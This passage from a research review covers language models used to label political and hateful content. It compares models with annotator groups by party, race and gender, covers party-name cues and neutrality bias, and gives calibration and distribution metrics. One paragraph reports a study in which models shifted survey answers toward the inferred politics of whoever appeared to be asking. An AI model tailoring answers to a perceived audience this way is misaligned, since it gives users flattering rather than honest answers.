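| Conspiracy and ideology | 15.5 | 9.5 | 0.01 |

The 2023 study of misogynistic tweets gives a rough guide to r. Workers within each political camp varied widely in how often they marked hate speech, which implies an r of roughly 0.2 to 0.35, though some of that variation is chance and r could be lower for labels that people rarely use. At 0.2, only the association between speculation and ideology remains significant. The two left-to-right trends would lose significance at about 0.16 for hate speech and 0.03 for speculation.

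Ideology may well have affected who called a post speculation, but the main difference was between centrists and everyone else. The evidence here that conservatives apply the "hate speech" label more often is weak. The comparison between parties is weaker still, because the Republican average comes from three people, and one unusually strict person among them could change it a lot. A better test would be to reassign the 34 people's politics at random many times, keeping each person's labels together, to see how often differences this large arise by chance.

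### Why some labels are easier to match

Agreement tends to be higher when a label refers to something a reader can find in the text. That helps explain why Nakamura and colleagues' coders agreed well on negative campaigning, which requires criticism of an opponent, but only at about chance level on emotive rhetoric, which their codebook defines partly by whether words "evoke feelings or reactions". Both are standard political science concepts, so the academic setting doesn't explain the gap. Whether a speech is emotive, like whether a post is offensive, depends on how readers respond.

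The definitions in the election study show how annotators' politics can affect their labels. The study counts false statements that damage a person's reputation as hate speech. Two annotators may agree on this rule and on what a post calling a candidate a criminal says, yet label the post differently because only one believes the accusation. Conspiracy is defined by features such as secret plots and elite deception, which are easier to recognize without deciding whether the claim is true. It had the best agreement in every comparison except recall.

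A related difficulty is telling hostility towards a group apart from criticism of a policy, which *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) identifies as the central problem in its hate speech task. A post demanding fewer immigrants could be either. The paper cites earlier research on German hate speech in which annotators agreed poorly even with detailed guidelines. Clearer rules helped with the Cold War documents because the coders had been unsure what to count, but such rules may help less when people know the rule but disagree about whether a particular post expresses contempt.

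Models also differ in how readily they apply such labels. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They tried 12 reasonable versions of the task, for example asking about one tweet at a time or six together. The median kappa between a model's own labels was 0.91 when it repeated the same version and 0.76 when the version changed. The median kappa between a model's labels and the human majority was 0.54. On average, GPT-5.4 called 18.6% of the tweets hate speech and GPT-4o-mini called 39.8%. Across all combinations of model and version, the figure ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

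Human labels also shift with the design of the task, but by less. The share of tweets receiving a label had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across five versions of the task given to humans, and nearly 6 points across the versions given to models. A researcher who uses one model and one prompt may therefore get very consistent answers that reflect an arbitrary threshold.

Political subject matter alone doesn't determine how closely models match human labels. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), five models rated how partisan 250 news segments were, and their ratings explained between 75% and 84% of the variation in average human ratings. Averaging the human ratings helped, since it removes much of the difference between individual raters.

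The match was much poorer in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which asked GPT-5 to sort news headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict into seven categories, such as "unbiased" and "biased against Israel". GPT-5 reached a kappa of 0.34 with the human labels, while the annotators reached 0.65 to 0.68 with each other. The annotators met weekly to discuss difficult cases, which gave them a shared understanding that the model lacked. GPT-5 often defaulted to "unbiased" for subtle texts.

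Written definitions did not help GPT-5 on a smaller set of the same material, where its kappa was 0.09 without them and 0.08 with them. This only hints that definitions have limits, because the researchers tested different numbers of posts in the two conditions and few posts in this set had a clearly biased label. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) is another exception to the pattern of models equalling people. Even the strongest models agreed with people substantially less than people agreed with each other when ranking arguments by political position.

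### What a score against the majority leaves out

Comparing a model with a majority label usually gives a higher score than comparing it with individuals. Nakamura and colleagues kept the texts, rules and model answers the same and replaced the three individual coders' labels with their majority vote, which raised the models' alpha by 0.08 on average. The increase came from discarding the minority answers, some of which may have been just as defensible. For the same reason, the election study's kappas, which use a majority, look somewhat better than the coder-by-coder figures from the political science tasks.

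The score also doesn't show who was outvoted. In the harder half of the political science tasks, the coders split two to one on 37% of texts. A model that matched the majority on every text would score 100% regardless of who was outvoted. If the three coders were outvoted equally often, the model would agree with each of them on about 88% of texts. If the same coder were outvoted every time, it would agree with the other two on every text and with that coder on only 63%. If that coder were the only conservative, the model would fail to reproduce the conservative label whenever the coders split, and only a comparison with each group's own labels could reveal this.

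## Do models side with one political group of annotators by default?

In the most direct test so far, unprompted models matched Democrats' labels slightly better than Republicans', by three to four percentage points. Some of that gap may come from how consistently each group answered. Studies of race, gender and education have found gaps of similar size, many of which change direction from one dataset to the next.

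### Democrats, Republicans and independents on LGBTQ+ news

Pofcher and colleagues directly tested whether models side with one political group by default, using comments on LGBTQ+ news that were each labeled by one Democrat, one Republican and one independent. They recruited 375 people to label 30 comments each, so each political group's labels come from about 125 people.

After an initial 1,950 comments, the researchers used a classifier to find comments that probably had one of the rarer labels, and then comments it classified with low confidence. The dataset therefore contains more support, hostility and ambiguity than ordinary comment sections. Their best classifier later labelled 77% of comments in ordinary sections irrelevant to LGBTQ+ people, so party gaps would probably be smaller there.

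Republicans agreed less with the other two groups (about 0.40) than Democrats and independents agreed with each other (0.48), and this gap persisted when the researchers reduced the four labels to "positive" and everything else. The 98 annotators who identified as LGBTQ+ agreed with the others at 0.45, so sexual orientation made less difference than party. This comparison is rough because the study did not separate the two traits.

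Pofcher and colleagues then trained three copies of Llama 3 8B, one on each group's labels, and ran them on 50,000 new comments from each of three news channels. The political difference remained after training: the Democratic and independent copies agreed at 0.67, while the Republican copy agreed with each of them at 0.57. Both figures are higher than those for people, probably because a model trained on many people's labels learns their shared tendencies and loses individual quirks.

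Some disagreements suggest that Republicans may have understood the question differently. One comment said there was "nothing to be ashamed of when having a transphobia". The Republican copy labelled it positive towards LGBTQ+ people, and the other two labelled it negative. A human Republican also gave a positive label to a comment that cheered a boycott with the slogan "GO WOKE GO BROKE". Neither comment seems friendly to LGBTQ+ people, so some annotators may have been rating the comment's tone, or their own agreement with it.

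The test of unprompted models used three systems with no further training. The table shows how often each system's label matched the label from each group's annotator.

| Model | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 58.6% | 55.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.5% | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 50.9% | 48.1% |

All three models matched Republicans least well. They matched independents almost as well as Democrats, so the result is better described as distance from Republicans than as closeness to Democrats. The choice of model mattered more than the annotators' party, since GPT-4o-mini matched Republicans better than either of the other models matched Democrats. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was widest for the label "positive", where GPT-4o-mini's F1 score was 0.72 against Democrats and 0.65 against Republicans, compared with 0.65 and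 0.62 on "negative".

A model can favour one party only where the parties disagree, so averaging over all comments makes the gap look small. A kappa of 0.41 with four possible answers implies that Democrats and Republicans labelled roughly 40% of the comments differently. GPT-4o-mini's entire 4.4-point gap comes from those comments, so on them it matched the Democrat about 11 points more often than the Republican.

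This could mean that the models read the comments more as Democrats do, or that Republicans answered less consistently. Suppose everyone shares the same view of the comments, but Democrats randomly give a different answer 40% of the time and Republicans 45%. A model that always gave the shared view would match Democrats five percentage points more often without any political lean. Noisier Republican answers would also explain why Republicans agreed less with both other groups.

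Having a second Republican and a second Democrat label each comment would help to separate these explanations. If the two Republicans agreed with each other as much as the two Democrats did, noise could not explain the gap. The paper reports no significance test for the gap. The results from the three models are also not independent confirmations, because the researchers scored all three against the same people.

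Other researchers have recorded annotators' politics without making this comparison. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, for example, scored its six models only against the majority label. The rest of the evidence about which annotators models agree with by default concerns attributes other than politics.

### Gaps by gender, race and education

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, concluded that models do not substantially under-represent particular groups. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label four datasets with three prompts for each, producing 75,223 labels. They estimated how an annotator's gender, race and education change the odds that a model agrees with them. The table shows which annotators the models agreed with more.

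| Task | Education | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media posts | No college degree | Not men | Not white |
| Offensiveness of social media comments | No college degree | Not men (GPT-4o mini only) | White |
| Politeness of emails | College degree | Not men | White |
| Toxicity of Wikipedia comments | No significant gap | Men | Not recorded |

Some of the politeness gaps were not statistically significant. The three models generally favoured the same groups within a dataset, but the favoured groups changed between datasets. A fixed preference for white annotators, for example, should have appeared in every dataset that recorded race. Brown and colleagues suggest that the gaps come from the texts, the task or how each project recruited its annotators. However, Occhipinti and colleagues found that unprompted models were closest to white and college-educated annotators.

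Brown and colleagues express the gaps as probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, which they consider small. The scale appears to be a converted odds ratio on which 0.5 means no preference. If so, the party gap on the LGBTQ+ comments can be converted to the same scale. GPT-4o-mini's odds of matching a Democrat were 0.596/0.404, or 1.48, and its odds of matching a Republican were 0.552/0.448, or 1.23. The ratio is 1.20, which converts to 1.20/2.20, or about 0.55. The two studies therefore differ mainly in how they describe a gap of this size. The study of LGBTQ+ comments describes it as closer alignment with liberals, while Brown and colleagues describe it as no substantial concern.

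In Brown and colleagues' analysis, the strongest predictor of agreement was how much the annotators disagreed with each other. They measured this with normalized entropy:

label entropy = −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log n

Here p(x) is the share of annotators who chose label x, and n is the number of labels. Entropy is 0 when everyone chooses the same label and rises as the answers spread out. It is bound to predict agreement to some extent, because if five annotators split three to two, no model can agree with more than three of them. The result also fits Nakamura and colleagues' finding that models and people struggle with the same texts.

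A model can lean politically even when entropy strongly affects its agreement with annotators. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican label the same 100 posts and agree on 80. A model gives the shared label on those 80 and sides with the Democrat on the other 20. Its agreement with the annotators is 100% on the undisputed posts and 50% on the disputed ones, a difference of 50 points. Its overall agreement is 100% with the Democrat and 80% with the Republican, a difference of 20 points. Entropy is therefore the stronger predictor of agreement, even though the model sides with the Democrat in every dispute.

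Brown and colleagues' regressions include group membership and entropy as separate predictors, which averages the group gap over easy and difficult texts. They could therefore miss a model that sides with one group mainly on disputed texts. To detect such a model, researchers would have to compare the groups on those texts alone, or let the effect of group membership vary with entropy.

### The gap between White and Black annotators

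Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, compared model ratings with those of annotators grouped by gender and ethnicity, using five datasets of offensive language and hate speech with 219,359 human labels. They averaged each group's ratings of each text and correlated these averages with the ratings of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Most gaps between groups were inconsistent across datasets. For example, both models followed women's ratings more closely in four datasets and men's in the fifth. Only the gap between White and Black annotators, shown here for GPT-4o mini, had the same direction in all five.

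| Dataset | Correlation with White annotators | Correlation with Black annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| NLPositionality | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| POPQUORN | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Group size may account for part of this. White annotators are a large majority in every dataset, so their average for a text usually combines more ratings. Averaging more ratings reduces noise, and a model will correlate better with a steadier average even if it is no closer to any individual White annotator. The same problem would affect a political comparison in a pool with twice as many liberals as conservatives. Drawing equal numbers of annotators from each group for every text would avoid it.

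Alipour and colleagues also ran a regression on individual labels, which avoids the averaging. The models gave exactly the same label as the annotator about 60% of the time. The odds of a match were 7% lower for Black annotators than for White ones, which would turn a 60% rate into about 58%. The odds were lower still for Asian annotators in this pooled analysis, but how they compared with other groups varied between datasets.

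Next, they added several confounders, meaning factors that could make a model seem to favour a group for some other reason:

- **Difficulty** measures how evenly the annotators' answers to a text were spread. If one group happened to receive harder texts, models would agree with it less. The formula is −Σ p(x) log[p(x) / (1/k)], where k is the number of possible answers. This equals the entropy of the labels minus log k, so it is nearly the same measure that Brown and colleagues used.
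- **Sensitivity** is an annotator's rank among the people who labelled the same text, with the most severe rating at the top. A group that happened to include stricter people would look closer to a model that flags readily.
- **Within-group agreement** measures how close an annotator's rating is to the average of their own gender or ethnic group. A model can't match a group well if its members disagree with each other.

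As expected, models agreed less with annotators on difficult texts, and more with stricter annotators and those who were typical of their group. Difficulty had by far the largest effect. The gap between Black and White annotators grew slightly, to 11% lower odds of agreement, or about 57% instead of 60%.

The study summarizes the regressions with a pseudo-R², which measures how much the predictors improve the fit over a model with no predictors. It was 0.015 for the regression with gender and ethnicity and 0.213 after the researchers added the confounders. The first regression also includes differences between the five datasets, so gender and ethnicity alone explain less than 0.015. The second also adds the severity of the label itself, which had the largest coefficient, so the confounders account for only part of the increase.

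A lean that matters can also produce a low pseudo-R². Suppose a model matches 60% of Democrats' labels and 55% of Republicans', with equal numbers of each. McFadden's pseudo-R², the most common version, would be about 0.002 for party. Even if the rates were 70% and 50%, it would be only about 0.03. Pseudo-R² measures how well party predicts whether a model will match a single label, but a small, steady lean can still change the results of a study that uses thousands of labels.

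### Why these results can't stand in for politics

Neither study tested political affiliation, and race and education are poor substitutes for it. In the Measuring Hate Speech data, for example, being Black and being liberal were only weakly correlated. A model could therefore agree more with liberal annotators without agreeing more with any racial group.

Averaging over mixed texts could also hide a political lean. Sap and colleagues found that liberals gave lower ratings than conservatives to posts in African American English but, in one of the two studies, higher ratings to anti-Black posts. A model that followed liberals on both could look neutral on average. A proper test would compare the model with each group separately for each kind of post.

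Alipour and colleagues' method would need changes before anyone used it to study politics, because some of their confounders may be part of how politics affects labels. If conservatives are less strict about anti-Black posts, their politics appears partly as a low sensitivity rank on those posts. A regression that holds sensitivity constant compares conservatives only with equally strict liberals, which removes much of the difference the researcher wants to measure. Controlling for difficulty causes a similar problem when a post is difficult because the parties disagree about it.

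Controlling for difficulty makes sense when groups received different texts by accident, but it is better to give both parties the same texts, as Pofcher and colleagues did. Three of the five datasets (Annotators with Attitudes, Measuring Hate Speech and the Social Bias Inference Corpus) record annotators' politics, so researchers could already run a version of this test on them.

### How a party's name changes the label

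A model can produce politically patterned labels without a description of the annotator, because the text can contain political cues and the model has learned from its training data what usually accompanies them. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested this by changing only the party a statement was attributed to.

The researchers took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and prepared five versions of each. One version named no party, as in "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." The others attributed the same sentence to the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. Two OpenAI models and two Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier, labelled every version as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration. They ran each model ten times and kept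 its most frequent answer. The table gives the approximate share of each label, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients for an average model.

| Party named | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 26% | 33% |
| Greens | 56% | 23% | 22% |
| Social Democrats | 49% | 25% | 27% |
| People's Party | 40% | 26% | 35% |
| Freedom Party | 26% | 24% | 50% |

Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding. The policy wording was identical in every row, but the share of positive labels was more than twice as high for the Greens as for the Freedom Party. The small effect of the People's Party was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for differences between statements.

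The experiment repeated one that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018) ran with ten human coders. Those coders also reacted to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party, but did not react significantly to those of the two centrist parties. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names affect models more than people. With matching statistical methods, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 46 percentage points for models and 22 for people.

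The 46-point figure is for a statement of average tone. Without a party name, the models would label such a statement neutral about 77% of the time, so a cue has plenty of room to change the answer. Across all 200 statements, many of which were clearly positive or negative, the average rise was smaller, at 14 points. The paper doesn't give an equivalent average for the human coders.

A party's name is useful evidence if a researcher wants to know what the party meant. "Objective", for example, could mean fair to immigrants or strict about admitting them, and knowing who wrote the sentence helps a reader guess which. But if the aim is to compare the parties' wording, the name biases the measurement, because the labels partly reflect what the models already associate with each party. Removing names before labelling would prevent this, though it may leave some statements ambiguous.

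The experiment shows that political associations can affect a label, but it does not show which political group's labels the models match, because the comparison did not use the coders' own politics. Agreement between the models and the coders varied with the party a statement was attributed to. GPT-4o's alpha with the human coders was 0.68 for statements attributed to the Social Democrats and 0.37 for those attributed to the Freedom Party.

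Subtler cues may have a similar effect. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) examined whether news articles that are more positive or negative about a topic also receive more liberal or conservative labels. For articles about elections and campaigns, human labels showed no significant link, but labels from GPT and Llama models that had not been trained on human labels did. The link disappeared after the researchers trained GPT on human labels. On strongly partisan topics, human and model labels showed a link in the same direction, but it was larger for the models without this training.

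The prompt can also contain cues about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave models survey questions with different introductions, including one from a researcher at the liberal Center for American Progress and one from a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Conservative introductions moved the answers a long way towards Republicans', while liberal ones moved them only slightly towards Democrats', because the answers were already close to Democrats' without any introduction. A labelling prompt that describes a research project could give similar cues, though the study tested opinions and not labels.

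### Models that flag too much or soften too much

Models also differ in how readily they use a harsh label, which can make them look partisan. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, compared three 7-billion-parameter models on standard sets of tweets. In the hate speech set, human annotators labeled 43% of the tweets as hateful, while Mistral labeled 75% as hateful and Qwen2.5 labeled 71%.

The third model, Zephyr, labeled 43% of the tweets as hateful, which was the correct share, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. On a separate set of tweets, it missed 73% of the offensive ones. Kotte suggests that the differences between the models come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The comparison can't confirm this, because the three models also differ in other ways.

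A model with a low threshold for flagging will tend to match whichever annotators flag the most. In the misogyny study, right-leaning workers flagged more tweets than left-leaning ones, so a model like Mistral might have looked conservative, but the same model might look liberal on posts that liberals flag more. This could help explain why models match different groups in different datasets. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that assigning an ideology to a small Llama model can also shift its threshold.

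On abortion, all three models labelled too few tweets as against. Human annotators had labelled 67.5% of 280 tweets as against abortion, 16.4% as in favour and 16.1% as neither. Zephyr labelled only 27.9% as against, and the other two each labelled 43.9%. Most of the difference went to "neither", a pattern that Kotte calls neutrality bias. Changing the prompt did not eliminate the bias. Mistral's share of "against" labels rose to 53.9% when it reasoned before answering, and fell to 37.1% when the prompt emphasized safety and fairness.

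A model could produce these numbers by moving the same proportion of tweets on each side to "neither", although the numbers look like a failure to recognize conservative views. Suppose a model moves 35% of the tweets on each side. The share against abortion falls from 67.5% to 43.9%, the same figure as for Mistral and Qwen2.5, and the share in favour falls from 16.4% to 10.7%. The first drop is about 24 percentage points and the second about 6 because more of the tweets were against abortion to begin with.

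Telling the two explanations apart would require the error rate for each side, or a dataset with equal numbers of tweets from each. Kotte reports neither for the tweets in favour of abortion. The evidence also comes from only one topic and three small models. Even if the models soften both sides equally, a study using their labels would make the debate look much less one-sided than the human labels do.

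### Television news and models with different leanings

If a model's political lean strongly affected its labels, models with different leanings should match human judgements to different degrees. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* provides a test of this. Three trained research assistants and five models scored the same 250 news segments on a scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Earlier research had described GPT models as left-leaning, Gemini as centrist and Grok as conservative.

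All three matched the assistants' average scores about equally well, with R² between 0.82 and 0.84. The two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-v3.1, had an R² of about 0.75. GPT-4o agreed with individual assistants almost as much as the assistants agreed with each other, with average kappas of 0.87 and 0.88.

The models scored the news differently, but the differences don't closely match their reported politics. On a larger sample of 10,000 episodes, Grok gave more extreme scores than GPT-4o at both ends of the scale, and Gemini gave more central ones. Llama 4 Scout scored news slightly further to the left than GPT-4o, even though earlier research had found its political leaning to be close to Grok's. A model's answers to political questionnaires may therefore poorly predict how it will label texts.

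The task also made agreement easier. Liberals and conservatives can both recognize that a segment promotes Republican positions, even if only one group likes it, whereas calling a comment hateful means judging it. The researchers also chose the 250 segments to cover the range from liberal to conservative as evenly as possible, so the sample includes many clear-cut cases, which make a high R² easier to reach than on typical news. This fits *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, where models were most reliable on strongly partisan topics.

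The comparison can't detect a lean that the models share with the assistants. The study doesn't report the assistants' politics, and it notes that they might have a liberal bias. Törnberg found such a shared bias when GPT-4, crowd workers and experts all guessed "Democrat" too often in identifying Twitter users' party. That error was detectable because the users' real party was known, but there is no equivalent fact about how partisan a news segment is. The nearest substitute would be to have Democrats and Republicans score the same segments and compare each model with both.

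## Does a model's confidence reflect how divided people are?

A model's confidence is a weak guide to how divided people are, although the way researchers ask for it makes a large difference. A model that leans towards one party's labels would do less damage if it were unsure about the posts that divide the parties, because researchers could accept its confident labels and have people label the rest. They could also use its probabilities to estimate how people would split. The labelling experiments on this question did not separate annotators by party, so the only direct evidence about party comes from survey opinions.

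### Calibration against a correct answer

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which they forecast an 80% chance of rain. For labels, the forecast is the probability that a model gives to its top answer, and researchers usually count that answer as correct if it matches the majority of annotators. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts texts into bins by the model's confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

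ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of texts in bin m, and N is the total number of texts. If a model labels 100 texts with 90% confidence and 70 of those labels are correct, the gap for that bin is 0.20.

This works when a label has a correct answer, such as which party a Twitter user belongs to, but it fails when people disagree about the label. Suppose 60% of people call each of 100 posts toxic and 40% do not. A model that gives "toxic" a probability of 1 every time always matches the majority, so its ECE is 0, even though 40% of people disagree. Another model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.6 every time, which is exactly the share of people who chose that label. It also always matches the majority, but its confidence is only 60%, so its ECE is 0.40.

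*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) found the same thing with real labels. It scored a classifier that reported how 100 people had voted on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Although this classifier reproduced the human division perfectly, its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a small language model trained on the task.

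Baan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, to make RoBERTa's probabilities less extreme. Its ECE fell to 0.03, which is nearly perfect. However, the average distance between its probabilities and the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is an exact match and 1 is no overlap. It also matched the votes almost exactly on fewer texts than before. A low ECE on contested labels is therefore poor evidence that a model's probabilities reflect human disagreement.

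### Comparing whole label distributions

The alternative is to compare the model's probabilities with the label distribution for each text. Baan and colleagues used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions across all answers. With two answers, it equals the model's error on either answer, so if annotators split 60–40 and the model gives the majority answer 100%, the distance is 0.40.

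Cross-entropy is an older choice:

cross-entropy = −Σ q(x) log p(x)

Here q(x) is the share of people who chose answer x, and p(x) is the probability the model gave it. For any given text, the score is lowest when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 60% on the 60–40 post scores 0.67, and a prediction of 99% scores 1.85.

The scores are hard to compare between texts because the lowest possible score rises with disagreement. On a post that everybody calls toxic, a prediction of 60% scores 0.51. That looks better than the 0.67 for a perfect prediction on the divided post, even though the 60% prediction is 40 points off. The score also becomes infinite if even one person chooses an answer that the model gave zero probability. The 2023 Learning With Disagreements competition used cross-entropy for tasks such as hate speech and misogyny detection. Because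 of such counterintuitive results, Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it in the 2025 edition with Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation, and with earth mover's distance for answers on a scale.

Earth mover's distance accounts for how far apart the answers are. It is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. The simplest way to calculate it is to add up the gaps between the cumulative shares. The table shows this calculation for the four men and four women who rated the Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies, from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive).

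| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of men up to this answer | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of women up to this answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 1.0. Moving the women's answers gives the same result, because half of the women move one step from A to B (0.5) and a quarter move two steps from E to C (0.5). Occhipinti and colleagues turn the distance into a similarity score by dividing it by the largest possible distance, which is 4 on a five-point scale, and subtracting the result from 1. The similarity between the men and the women is 0.75, although their average ratings are identical.

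By the same measure, the probabilities that the unprompted Llama model gave for this comment are closer to the men's answers (a similarity of 0.76) than to the women's (0.64).

A score of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds, because if a whole group chose C, a model that gave every answer a probability of 0.2 would still score 0.70. The score can also fail to reflect the kind of error that matters most for politics. If half a group chose A and half chose E, a model that was certain of C would score 0.5, and so would a model that was certain of A. Total variation differs between these two models, so both measures are worth reporting.

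### Getting a distribution from a model

A researcher can get a distribution of answers from a model by reading the probabilities of the answer tokens, by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by asking the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared similar methods by having models estimate how particular groups, including Democrats and Republicans, answered survey questions and rated their interest in books. For the second method, each model wrote 30 answers in a single reply instead of being asked the question repeatedly. The table gives the average total variation between the models' estimates and the real answers.

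| Model | Answer-token probabilities | 30 answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

The answer-token probabilities were too concentrated on one answer and did worse than giving every answer the same probability, which would have had an error of 0.363. Temperature scaling reduced GPT-4's error to 0.273, so its probabilities did contain useful information. The method with 30 answers is also limited, because even 30 random draws from the correct distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average.

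Repeated sampling has the same problem because it draws from the same concentrated probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer survey questions as personas with a party, race, sex, age, education and income. When they asked a persona the same question 50 times, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. The pooled answers of 100 personas differed from the real survey results by 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked GPT-4o once for the percentages. Copying the attributes of real respondents into the personas didn't help.

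Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, can't fix such extreme probabilities. If the raw scores of the top two answers differ by g, the odds between them at temperature T are e^(g/T). Jang and colleagues found gaps above 14 on some tasks. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI allowed, a gap of 14 still gives odds of about 1,100 to 1. Turning that gap into a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

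Changing the prompt between calls worked better. When Jang and colleagues varied the answer order, the question wording and the position of the persona, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The gaps between Democratic and Republican personas also followed the real party gaps more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. This tests party directly, but on policy opinions, which may be easier to predict than people's labels for a particular post.

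Repeated sampling has also performed poorly on labels. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled the emotion in each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. The spread of a model's answers correlated with the spread of people's answers at only 0.20 to 0.24. A RoBERTa model trained on labels from the same dataset reached 0.47.

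Higher temperatures brought all four models' distributions somewhat closer to the human ones, but GPT-5.4-mini became no better at identifying the comments that divided people, with a correlation of 0.22 at temperature 0 and 0.21 at temperature 1. Extra randomness spreads out a model's answers, but not necessarily on the texts that divide people. Models disagree with each other more on those texts, so asking several models may be more informative than asking one repeatedly.

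Stated percentages are usually the best of the three methods, but their accuracy depends on what the model has learned about the people being described, which a researcher can't verify without human labels. Asking a model how confident it is also differs from asking what share of annotators would agree, because a model can be rightly certain that most people would call a post toxic even when 40% disagree. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models gave worse-calibrated answers than base models when asked how confident they were.

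Stated percentages can also be worse than repeated sampling for predicting the majority label. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared the two methods in 120 pairs of otherwise identical setups. Stated percentages identified divisive texts better in 95% of the pairs, but predicted the majority label better in only 28%. A project that needs both may have to prompt the model separately for each.

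### Why instruction tuning concentrates probability

A base model learns to predict the next token in text by many authors. Its training minimizes cross-entropy, so if 60% of similar passages continue with "toxic" and 40% with "not toxic", the best prediction gives "toxic" a probability of 0.6. Training therefore pushes base models to reproduce the variation in that text.

Training with rewards changes that incentive. Suppose a model says "toxic" with probability p, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if a randomly chosen person agrees with it:

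expected reward = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The reward is highest when p = 1, so the model does best by always giving the majority answer, however narrow the majority. Developers often penalize large departures from the base model, which limits this effect but doesn't remove the incentive.

Jang and colleagues traced the change in OLMo-2, a model whose developers released a version from every stage of training. They asked each version to produce answers in specified proportions and measured the total variation distance between its answers and those proportions. The distance grew at each stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Extensive additional training on code didn't have this effect on Qwen2.5. The code-trained version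 scored 0.168, close to the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

Rewards can't explain the first increase in OLMo-2, because training on example answers doesn't use them. A likely cause is that such training usually gives only one answer per request. When Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained models on majority labels alone in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, the models' probabilities similarly moved towards 0 or 1, even for texts on which annotators disagreed.

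A tuned model may settle on a different answer from its base model's most likely one. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which asked models to pick a number, one base model's most likely answer was 17, with a probability of 0.178. After instruction tuning, it was 15, with a probability of 0.993. If the same is true of labels, near-certainty doesn't guarantee that a model has found the most common human answer. Greater confidence doesn't imply greater accuracy either. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that instruction tuning consistently raised confidence on question-answering tests but changed accuracy little.

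Switching to a base model isn't a simple solution. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how spread out the probabilities were on a scale from 0 (all on one answer) to 1 (equal for all five answers). Base models averaged 0.919 and instruction-tuned models 0.274. The base models' probabilities were so close to equal that they gave little information about any particular text, and the instruction-tuned models matched annotator groups better, by 0.077 on the similarity score.

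### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning could help a model think of several readings of a post, or it could lead the model to settle on one. Ni and colleagues tested this on hate speech, three kinds of emotion and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared chat models that answered immediately, the same models told to reason step by step, and DeepSeek-R1 models, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

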